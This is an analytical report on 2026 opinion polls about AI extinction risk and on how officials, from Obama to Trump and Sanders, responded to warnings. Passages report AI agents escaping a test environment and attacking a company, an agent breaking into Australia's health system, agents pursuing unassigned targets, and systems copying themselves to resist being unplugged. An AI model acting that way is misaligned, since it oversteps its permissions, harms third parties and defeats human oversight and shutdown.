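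YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports that concern also rose in Britain after the same September warnings.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Pollsters asked about human survival several times after AI company staff gave public warnings that September. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом*, a Russian news report on the same poll, adds that 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw no risk. The remaining 15% gave none of these answers.

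Later that month, 73% of Americans said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that only 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction in a poll from 9–13 October. More people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make decisions without it (62%) and increasing inequality (54%).

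The most direct question about dismissal was in a Russian online survey of 1,800 adults in early November, where respondents had to say whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reports that 59% chose "justified" and 31% chose "exaggerated". The two answers were equally easy to choose, whereas asking people how concerned they are presents concern as the normal response.

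The headline figures in these polls range from 33% to 73%, but the American results look much more alike after sorting the answers by strength:

| Poll | Strong worry | Milder worry | Little or no worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, September | 37% (almost certain or significant risk) | 26% (moderate risk) | 22% |
| Quinnipiac, September | 38% (very concerned) | 35% (somewhat concerned) | 25% |
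| ABC, October | 33% (high risk) | | |
| Russian survey, November | 18% (definitely justified) | 41% (rather justified) | 31% |

About a third of Americans are strongly worried, and a little under a quarter see little or no danger. Fewer reject it completely. In Politico's poll, 7% said there was no threat, and in Quinnipiac's, 11% said they were not concerned at all. The claim that the public treats the danger as fiction is therefore false for Americans in late 2026, and it was already doubtful in 2023, when nearly half said they were concerned.

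### How the wording changes the result

The Politico figures can support very different headlines. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* adds up the first three answers. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) is closer to the question, since people can see a moderate risk without feeling afraid. If "could" means any risk above zero, the total should also include the 15% who saw a very small risk, which brings it to 78%. Counting only those who thought AI destroying humanity was almost certain gives 17%.

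The answer options also affect the results. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% can reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about it but is unlikely to call it a "high risk". That person would count among the worried in Quinnipiac's 73% but not in ABC's 33%. In *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter argued that YouGov, though a reputable pollster, probably biases its results by asking "how concerned, if at all" people are. The words "if at all" let people say they are not concerned, but the question still brings up a danger that many of them had not been thinking about.

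Some answers make sense only if people interpret the questions loosely. In a YouGov survey about nine possible causes of human extinction, 70% of Americans thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, compared with 44% for AI and 25% for an alien invasion. Yet in another YouGov survey, only 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. Nuclear weapons are a technology, so people seem to have taken the word to mean things like phones and computers. The 25% figure for an alien invasion also suggests that "somewhat likely" often means little more than "I can imagine it".

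The phrase "threaten human survival" does not specify how the threat would arise. When Quinnipiac's pollsters asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Some of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of a government or terrorist with an AI-designed weapon. Such a weapon would be an existential risk if it could kill everyone, but it doesn't require superintelligence or a loss of human control. Respondents had to choose one answer, so those who chose human misuse may fear autonomous AI too. CBS News asked about the two dangers separately and found that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own to harm people, and an even larger share worried about misuse.

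Support for slowing AI varies just as much with the wording. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured pausing the development of more advanced AI and 31% wanted it to continue. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 30% supported stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% supported slowing down. CBS News reports that very few people wanted to stop AI completely. These results are compatible because a pause is temporary and a conditional stop may be too, while a complete stop is permanent.

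News reports can also confuse one poll question with another. 72news.ru presents its figures as the shares who see such risks in the six countries Politico's pollsters surveyed, including 50.8% in Britain, 48.3% in France and 45.1% in Germany. Its figure for the United States, 47.7%, matches the share who wanted a pause and is far below the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk, so the figures for the other countries are probably also about a pause.

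Wording affects experts' answers too. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Other researchers in the survey gave a median of 10% for the same outcome caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause the outcome, so this looks like another case of the conjunction fallacy.

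### Concern, probability and votes

A person who says a danger is likely may not have a high probability in mind. SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. But when Coleman and colleagues asked Americans for a number, the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century from all causes was 5%. The two samples differed, and the Yahoo question apparently set no deadline, so some people may have been thinking of the distant future. Even so, the answers are hard to reconcile unless many people use "likely" for chances well below one half.

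In an AP-NORC poll, eight in ten Americans thought the government should prioritize keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). But only 35% named AI among the most important issues for their vote in AP-NORC's survey of 8–12 October (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026). People could choose several issues, and 85% chose the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran. In exit polls for the November elections, voters most often picked the economy as their most important issue, followed by the state of democracy (CBS News, 2026).

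People may give AI so little weight in their vote for reasons other than disbelief. Politicians can act on prices and health care now, and voters feel the results. To vote on an issue, people also need a candidate who offers something different on it. The full report on the ABC poll, reprinted in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, shows that 49% of Americans trusted neither party to handle AI, and two-thirds thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate it. Someone who holds both views wants more regulation but has no obvious party to vote for.

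Others feel that nothing they do will matter. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, who brought up *The Terminator* and said that people relate to it. He said he had no way to control where AI was going, and his greatest worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. One interview can't show how common this view is, but it shows that someone can mention a film while taking the risk seriously, and still worry more about losing a job.

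A commenter in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* saw the same pattern in climate change. More than half of the young people in one survey thought humanity was doomed, but votes for green parties in Europe had not surged. People also keep using the technology they fear. SmarterArticles notes that 85% of chatbot users in the Yahoo survey found the programs at least somewhat helpful. It is consistent to fear the technology and still use it, because a person who gives up a chatbot loses something useful and makes almost no difference to the risk.

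Priorities can change quickly after an event. The director of political data at The Argument, an American magazine, compared AI with abortion when speaking to the magazine. Before the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, polls showed that doing so would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans that year. By the same reasoning, a serious AI accident could turn mild concern into votes, and polls taken beforehand can't show how large the change would be.

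### Who dismisses the risk

People who never use AI are less worried about the danger than those who do. In its survey of nine causes of extinction, YouGov found that 37% of people who never used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 63% of those who used them somewhat or very often. MarketingProfs reports a similar result for knowledge, with 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI concerned, compared with 36% of all participants. But participants judged their own knowledge, and people who already worry about AI may read more about it.

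The age pattern in the United States is the opposite of the one in Russia. In the United States, people under 30 express more concern about AI than people of 60 or older, according to the Los Angeles Times. In the Russian survey, 41% of adults under 30 called the fear of losing control exaggerated, compared with 24% of those over 60. Growing up with computers therefore does not by itself make people more or less worried.

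Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. They tended to see AI as a controllable tool, while the more worried experts saw it as an agent that people might not be able to control.

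Field's result suggests that some experts dismiss arguments they have never encountered. But the dismissal may also come first, since someone who initially finds an argument weak has little reason to learn its terms. Few astronomers can explain the houses of a horoscope, for example, but that is not why they reject astrology. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to teach the arguments to a random half of a group of unconcerned experts and see whether their views changed.

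Experts disagree widely about the risk. The Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the probability at 60–80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said nobody knew enough to give a number. Fifty people chosen by a newspaper can't represent their professions, and the three Chalmers professors may have influenced each other.

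## How officials have responded to warnings

Officials who decide whether to act on warnings about AI usually give their reasons in public. In October 2016 a committee of the Obama White House wrote in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* that long-term fears about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". The committee accepted what it called the consensus of experts in private companies that AI with general human abilities was at least decades away. President Obama gave a different reason in an interview with *Wired* that autumn. He joked that somebody just had to stay close to the power cord, which assumed that people could control the danger.

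A House of Lords committee came closer to calling the danger fiction. Its April 2018 report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?*, described AI in popular culture as "light-years away" from a more mundane reality. That was true of the systems of 2018, the report's main subject. But the British government wrote in its 2021 National AI Strategy, before ChatGPT existed, that it took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" general AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with people's.

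### The extinction statement of 2023

At a White House briefing in March 2023, a reporter quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone on Earth would die unless AI development stopped, and people in the room laughed. At a Senate hearing in May, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted an old remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs. Blumenthal took AI seriously, but he replaced an unfamiliar danger with one that senators already knew how to discuss.

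Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction. The signatories included Altman, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and a member of Congress, Ted Lieu of California. These names made it harder for officials to say that only outsiders believed in the danger, though officials could now say that companies were advertising the power of their own products.

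Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the whole sentence in her annual speech to the European Parliament that September. She proposed an international panel of scientists like the one that assesses climate change. The EU's AI law of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Her speech was not a major cause of this requirement, because the Parliament had already voted in June 2023 for rules on such models.

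The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said in October 2023 that humanity could lose control of AI completely in the most unlikely but extreme cases. He added that people did not need to lose sleep over it. At his summit at Bletchley Park the next week, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that mentioned possible "catastrophic" harm. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, agreed in a speech in London that the largest threats were profound. But she asked whether losing his health care because of a faulty algorithm was not existential for an elderly man.

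In February 2024 another Lords committee made the "far off" objection more specific. It judged that existential risks were almost certain not to appear within three years and highly likely not to appear within ten. If none has appeared by February 2027, when the first period ends, that will be only weak evidence of the committee's good judgement, because most people who warn about AI would have made the same three-year forecast.

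Surveys of officials are rare. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local American officials in 2022 and 2023, and many said they felt poorly prepared to make decisions about AI. Most supported government regulation, and most Republican officials had come to support it by 2023. The harms they expected included surveillance, false information and political division, so their support for regulation does not show that they feared extinction.

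National legislators still did little. Bowden reports in *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* that in December 2025 Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, complained that Congress had not had "one single word of serious discussion" about the technology. He exaggerated, since Congress had held hearings in 2023, but it had spent important parts of 2025 debating whether to stop the states from regulating AI.

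### The warnings of September 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked another company. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic after four months as a researcher, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on aligning AI with human interests, publicly agreed. The Los Angeles Times' *It's going to be fine* reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter in July asking for a way for countries to jointly slow automated AI research.

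Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within days. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, describes proposals ranging from a select committee on AI to a compulsory "kill switch" and an outright ban on superintelligence. One senior Democrat said anonymously of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. This response resembles the absurdity heuristic because it treats an extreme claim as a reason to doubt the speaker. It may also reflect experience, since legislators hear many alarming predictions from people who want something.

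On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI was speeding up the development of its own successors, and the July attack had shown a large group of agents pursuing targets nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then negotiate with rivals such as China.

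Amodei also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone well, so researchers would have learned little from extra time to study them. This is a reasonable explanation for rejecting a slowdown in one year and wanting one in another, but it is also convenient for a company that spent the intervening years catching up with its rivals.

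Altman agreed with Amodei and said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*. Ten years after his joke about the power cord, Obama told Democrats to put AI at the centre of their agenda. Coxon had in effect answered that joke when he told CBS News that people could not simply unplug a dangerous system, because it might already have copied itself to other computers.

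### President Trump's replies

Donald Trump used several different grounds for dismissal within two weeks:

| When (2026) | What he said | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Week of 8 September | "We'll always have something to stop them" | It can be controlled |
| 14 September | AI taking over the world is a "HOAX", and a conspiracy against AI pleases only China | Those who warn are insincere |
| 14 September | The only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president | It can be controlled |
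| 14 September | Why would the heads of AI companies want regulation? | Those who warn are insincere |
| 21 September | "Robots" will not be attacking humans any time soon | It is far off |

The first three statements appear in the two Los Angeles Times articles. The question about company heads comes from Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. The remark about robots comes from *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026), published by Raw Story, a partisan site. Amodei had warned about software, but Trump spoke of robots, which also made the danger sound like something from a film.

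These replies don't fit together well, because nobody would need a president as a guardrail against a hoax. They share the conclusion that the government should not pass new rules. Trump also told reporters that his real concern was losing the race in AI, which explains that conclusion better than any of the reasons in the table. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how personal Trump made the debate, and one of Trump's posts mocked Amodei for pretending to be a "perfect little angel".

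The president's words don't reflect everything his administration did. In June, after Anthropic told officials about its powerful model Mythos, Trump had ordered a framework for the government to oversee how the most advanced systems are released. Its details are classified. An unnamed senior industry source told the Los Angeles Times that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the government's cyber director were the most worried officials, but that most of the administration wanted to go faster. Mythos was extraordinarily good at hacking, and the government's own specialists could check this. As with *WarGames*, officials moved quickly on the part of the danger they could confirm.

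### The accord and the bills

On 29 September, fifteen days after the "HOAX" posts, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of the largest AI companies. The companies promised to set up internal teams to monitor what their systems can do, work with outside auditors and create an independent committee to oversee the teams. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, says Trump called the accord morally binding. After a follow-up meeting in Washington, the companies agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026 and to convene the committee by 31 January 2027.

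Signing the accord did not require Trump to accept the warnings. Someone who believes companies can control AI can ask them to do so and oppose a law without contradicting themselves. The deadlines make the promises easier to check, but a company that misses a deadline does not break the law.

The accord concerns "Super Intelligence", which may not mean what readers expect. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most documents. According to RadarOnline's *Trump Renews War on 'Artificial Intelligence'* (2026), the order applies the new name to the existing legal definition of AI, so it covers ordinary chatbots. Agencies must therefore use the word most associated with an AI takeover, which Trump called a hoax, for AI in general.

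Legislators who want to ban superintelligence use the word in its older sense. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on 8 September that bills in the United States and Britain sought to ban it for fear that AI would escape human control. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to outlaw superintelligent systems and pause other advanced AI work until safety rules exist. A rival proposal by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would put government auditors inside AI companies and create a federal kill switch.

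A ban on superintelligence has a practical problem that an audit does not. Developers often learn what a system can do only after training it, so the ban has to prohibit something measurable beforehand, such as training runs above a certain size. A limit that is too low stops useful and harmless systems, but if it is too high, better algorithms may allow someone to build superintelligence without reaching it.

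None of these American bills had become law by early December. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) attributes the lack of progress largely to Republicans who followed Trump's lead. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so supporters would need many Republican votes.

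### Statements in November and December

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving". He argued that AI now had enough intelligence and lacked only specialist knowledge, practical connections to other systems and experiments. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes his view that people could hardly keep control of AI that improved itself without limit. He called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable and to ask only how to make it safe.

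Wang's case relied partly on mathematics. The day before, a mathematician at Anthropic had claimed to have used Claude to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Raj (2026) points out in *Superintelligence is arriving* that mathematicians were still checking the proof. Even a correct proof would be little evidence about fields such as biology, where AI must wait for experiments. Wang also followed his warning with a message praising Meta's record on safety, so a sceptic could reasonably read both as Meta's account of itself.

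Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, and reports differed on what Anthropic had done. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) says the company was halting development of its most advanced models, while IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* says it would delay training the next one. Amodei's post accompanying the essay supports the second account, saying that "we've delayed pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks". Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data.

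Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January and may postpone it again if its security and alignment work is not ready, according to an essay quoted in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. No incident prompted the decision. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay does not apply to the company's other research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

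One part of Anthropic's announcement was a pause in the general release of new frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. Anthropic also barred each newly trained frontier model from research on more capable successors for 14 days. Amodei wants Congress to make all leading companies wait 60 to 90 days. His other proposals include compulsory risk assessments, independent tests, evaluators inside companies, and a rule that companies may not pass certain levels of capability until their safety measures improve.

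Sanders told the Senate on 2 December that AI was a national emergency, citing Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a few decades. According to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, the recent events he mentioned included a rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks in Britain, an OpenAI agent's break-in to Australia's health care system, and disruptions to flights, banks and email. Such disruptions can have many causes, and an attack by a person using AI is not a loss of human control. Most of his examples therefore support rules against misuse better than they support the fear of extinction, though the Australian case is the closest to that fear.

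Sanders said that people who call him an alarmist are asking the public to trust the billionaires who own the AI companies. He acknowledged that his critics might be right, but said, "I would rather be safe than sorry." That is a good reason to take precautions with few drawbacks, but it does not settle whether to ban superintelligence, because a ban would have major drawbacks too, including any delay to medical advances.

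### From fiction to insincerity

Officials accused the companies of self-interest well before September 2026. In Paris in February 2025, Vice-President JD Vance said that when a massive incumbent asks for safety rules, people should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. That October, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. The Lords committee had also warned in 2024 that companies might gain too much influence over the rules.

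The charge of self-interest became more useful as the people giving the warnings changed. In 2016 many of the best-known warnings came from academics and writers who weren't selling AI, and an official who doubted them could more easily call the idea remote or fantastic. Since 2023 the heads of AI companies have given similar warnings, which makes it harder to call the idea a fantasy and easier to question the speakers' motives. But the older objection that the idea is far-fetched has persisted. Trump made his remark about robots a week after his posts about a hoax, and the anonymous Democrat objected to the prediction itself without mentioning money.

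This shift is an impression from prominent statements, because nobody appears to have counted the reasons officials give for their objections across a full set of speeches. Reporters also prefer to quote striking objections. A legislator who thinks the danger is small and would rather work on housing may never say so in public.

Not all Republicans suspect a commercial motive. Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida asked for a special session of Congress on AI, Obernolte co-sponsored a bill, and the Republican leader of the Senate, John Thune, worked with Democrats on a law against the most catastrophic risks. Sacks thinks the companies are asking for rules that would help them. Sanders distrusts the companies at least as much, but he thinks they need much stricter rules than they have asked for. Suspicion about motives therefore does not by itself explain why someone dismisses a warning.

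### The sceptics' case and the replies to it

In September, Sacks gave the fullest official version of the argument that the companies' warnings served their own interests. He told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending they needed permission. In his view, they wanted an exemption from competition law so they could form a cartel, and a government approval process might also protect them from enormous damages claims if their products enabled a serious cyberattack.

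Much of this is sensible. Companies do gain when rules exclude rivals, and Anthropic showed in November that a company can slow down without permission. But one company's delay may do little for safety if the others continue. According to Amodei, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay would use up half a three-month lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

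Amodei also rejects the protection that Sacks suspected him of wanting. In passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that companies which follow new safety laws should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He wants regulation as well, because he thinks liability alone is not enough. One reason to agree with him about the worst cases is that nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, and a court can't make a company pay more than it owns.

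The software blog Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, calls Anthropic's delay self-interested. Anthropic began selling shares on 19 November and published the essay eleven days later. Nobody outside the company had seen the original date for pretraining or could verify the new one, and the company alone decides when it is satisfied. Anthropic had also already disclosed the delay in its share prospectus on 26 October.

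The prospectus supports the charge but also weakens it. Anthropic listed the delay there among the risks to investors, where a false statement can bring legal penalties, so the delay is probably real. The company's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but this is little help in judging the company's motives because funds that follow a major index had to buy the shares that day. Still, the rise makes it hard to argue that investors saw the delay as a serious sacrifice.

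The charge is less convincing when applied to employees who resign. Coxon gave up his shares in Anthropic, so he did not stand to gain from a higher share price, although he did gain a very large audience. Giving up the shares is evidence that he is honest, but it is not evidence that his forecast is correct, because people can sincerely believe something false.

Sceptics also object that the scenarios are speculative. No AI system has come close to killing everyone, and each step from today's agents to extinction is uncertain. The July attack showed that agents can pursue aims nobody gave them, which is evidence for one step, but it caused little damage. Amodei's warning about the internet is more useful than most because it has a date. If no AI system has the ability he described by September 2027, he will have been wrong about how soon the danger would arrive, though not necessarily about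 the danger itself.

Harris's 2023 question raises another objection, that distant dangers draw attention away from people AI already harms. The experiments on headlines found little sign of this among individuals, but a legislature has limited time for debate. A politician can at least address both subjects together, as Sanders did when he spoke about jobs, privacy and children as well as extinction. A single law could also cover both. Compulsory testing, for example, could check whether a system helps people carry out cyberattacks today and whether it shows signs of escaping control. Other measures do compete for legislators' time, because a waiting period for new models would not help someone who was refused treatment by a faulty algorithm.

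The remaining objection is that early rules may become permanent. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that expensive rules would let today's leading companies write the law and shut out newcomers. He also points out that Amodei wants to give officials power to stop AI systems but doesn't say who would restrain those officials. Le Pogam runs an AI business, so he has an interest too. Rules limited to the most capable systems would exempt most small companies but would still make it harder for them to become large ones.

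Amodei proposes a federal law that sets a minimum and lets states go further in most areas. This prevents Congress from locking in weak rules, but it would not help if the rules were too strict or badly designed. An expiry date would address those problems better, since legislators would have to re-examine the evidence before renewing the rules. Waiting to legislate also has lasting effects, because no later law could reverse a permanent loss of human control.

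Some critics think the proposed rules would do too little. Casar wants a ban, and says in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that blog posts are nice but laws are better. The blogger thezvi supports most of Amodei's principles but doubts that they could force a reluctant company to behave well. A company could write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. He adds that the leading companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

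### What officials risk by acting

An official can take a warning seriously and still have good reasons to wait. Members of the House of Representatives face an election every two years. If a member believes there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years, spread evenly, the chance that it happens in the current term is only about 1%, while the cost of slowing a large industry begins at once. When Coxon's warning appeared, the House had four working days left before the November election, and many Democrats spoke of AI as a task for 2027. Voters gave them little reason to hurry, since far more named prices than AI as a priority.

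Few legislators have staff who can judge a technical claim, and Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. The Democrat who doubted Coxon told Solender that it would be "a waste" for the member's own staff to study AI in depth if a select committee could do it for everyone. Sharing the work that way would be efficient, but until such a committee exists, nobody does it. Some members also disliked the idea because the new committee might take subjects away from their own committees.

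False alarms can end officials' careers. In 1976 the American government vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never arrived. Several hundred of them developed a paralysing illness, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job. An official who prevents a real disaster may get little more credit, because the public notices the burden of the precaution but doesn't see the disaster it prevented. An official who waits along with everyone else is less open to blame, and can say afterwards that the experts disagreed.

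Money may have a similar effect. Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* reports that Sanders urged senators to resist hundreds of millions of dollars in campaign contributions and lobbying from technology companies. These sums do not show how many votes the money changed. Some AI companies also ask for regulation, so the industry's money does not all go to one side.

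Officials are slow to act even when they agree with a warning, as the uranium committee of 1939 was. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. He notes that within four years, the length of one presidential term, AI went from barely writing a line of working code to writing most of the code at the leading companies. A law that takes two years to pass may therefore regulate systems that nobody uses any more, which is a reason to put broad duties in the law and let an agency update the details.

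Officials most openly cite rivalry with China as their reason for waiting. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said in September that Congress could not impose a moratorium because China would overtake the United States. He accepted that companies must make their models safe, so his argument is not one of the four grounds for dismissal. A person can believe that AI may kill everyone and still fear that a careless rival will build it first. Chalmers heard the same argument from cadets at West Point.

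The argument is much stronger against a long pause than a short delay. If American companies lead Chinese ones by 6 to 12 months, as Amodei says, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. Amodei and thezvi add that the United States can slow China by restricting its access to advanced chips. The argument also assumes that China would not agree to slow down. On the day of Trump's "HOAX" posts, China's spy chief warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party's control of the country, though its foreign ministry accused others of spreading fear. Later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Agreeing to slow down would be much harder, because each government would need a way to check that the other was not secretly training a more powerful system.
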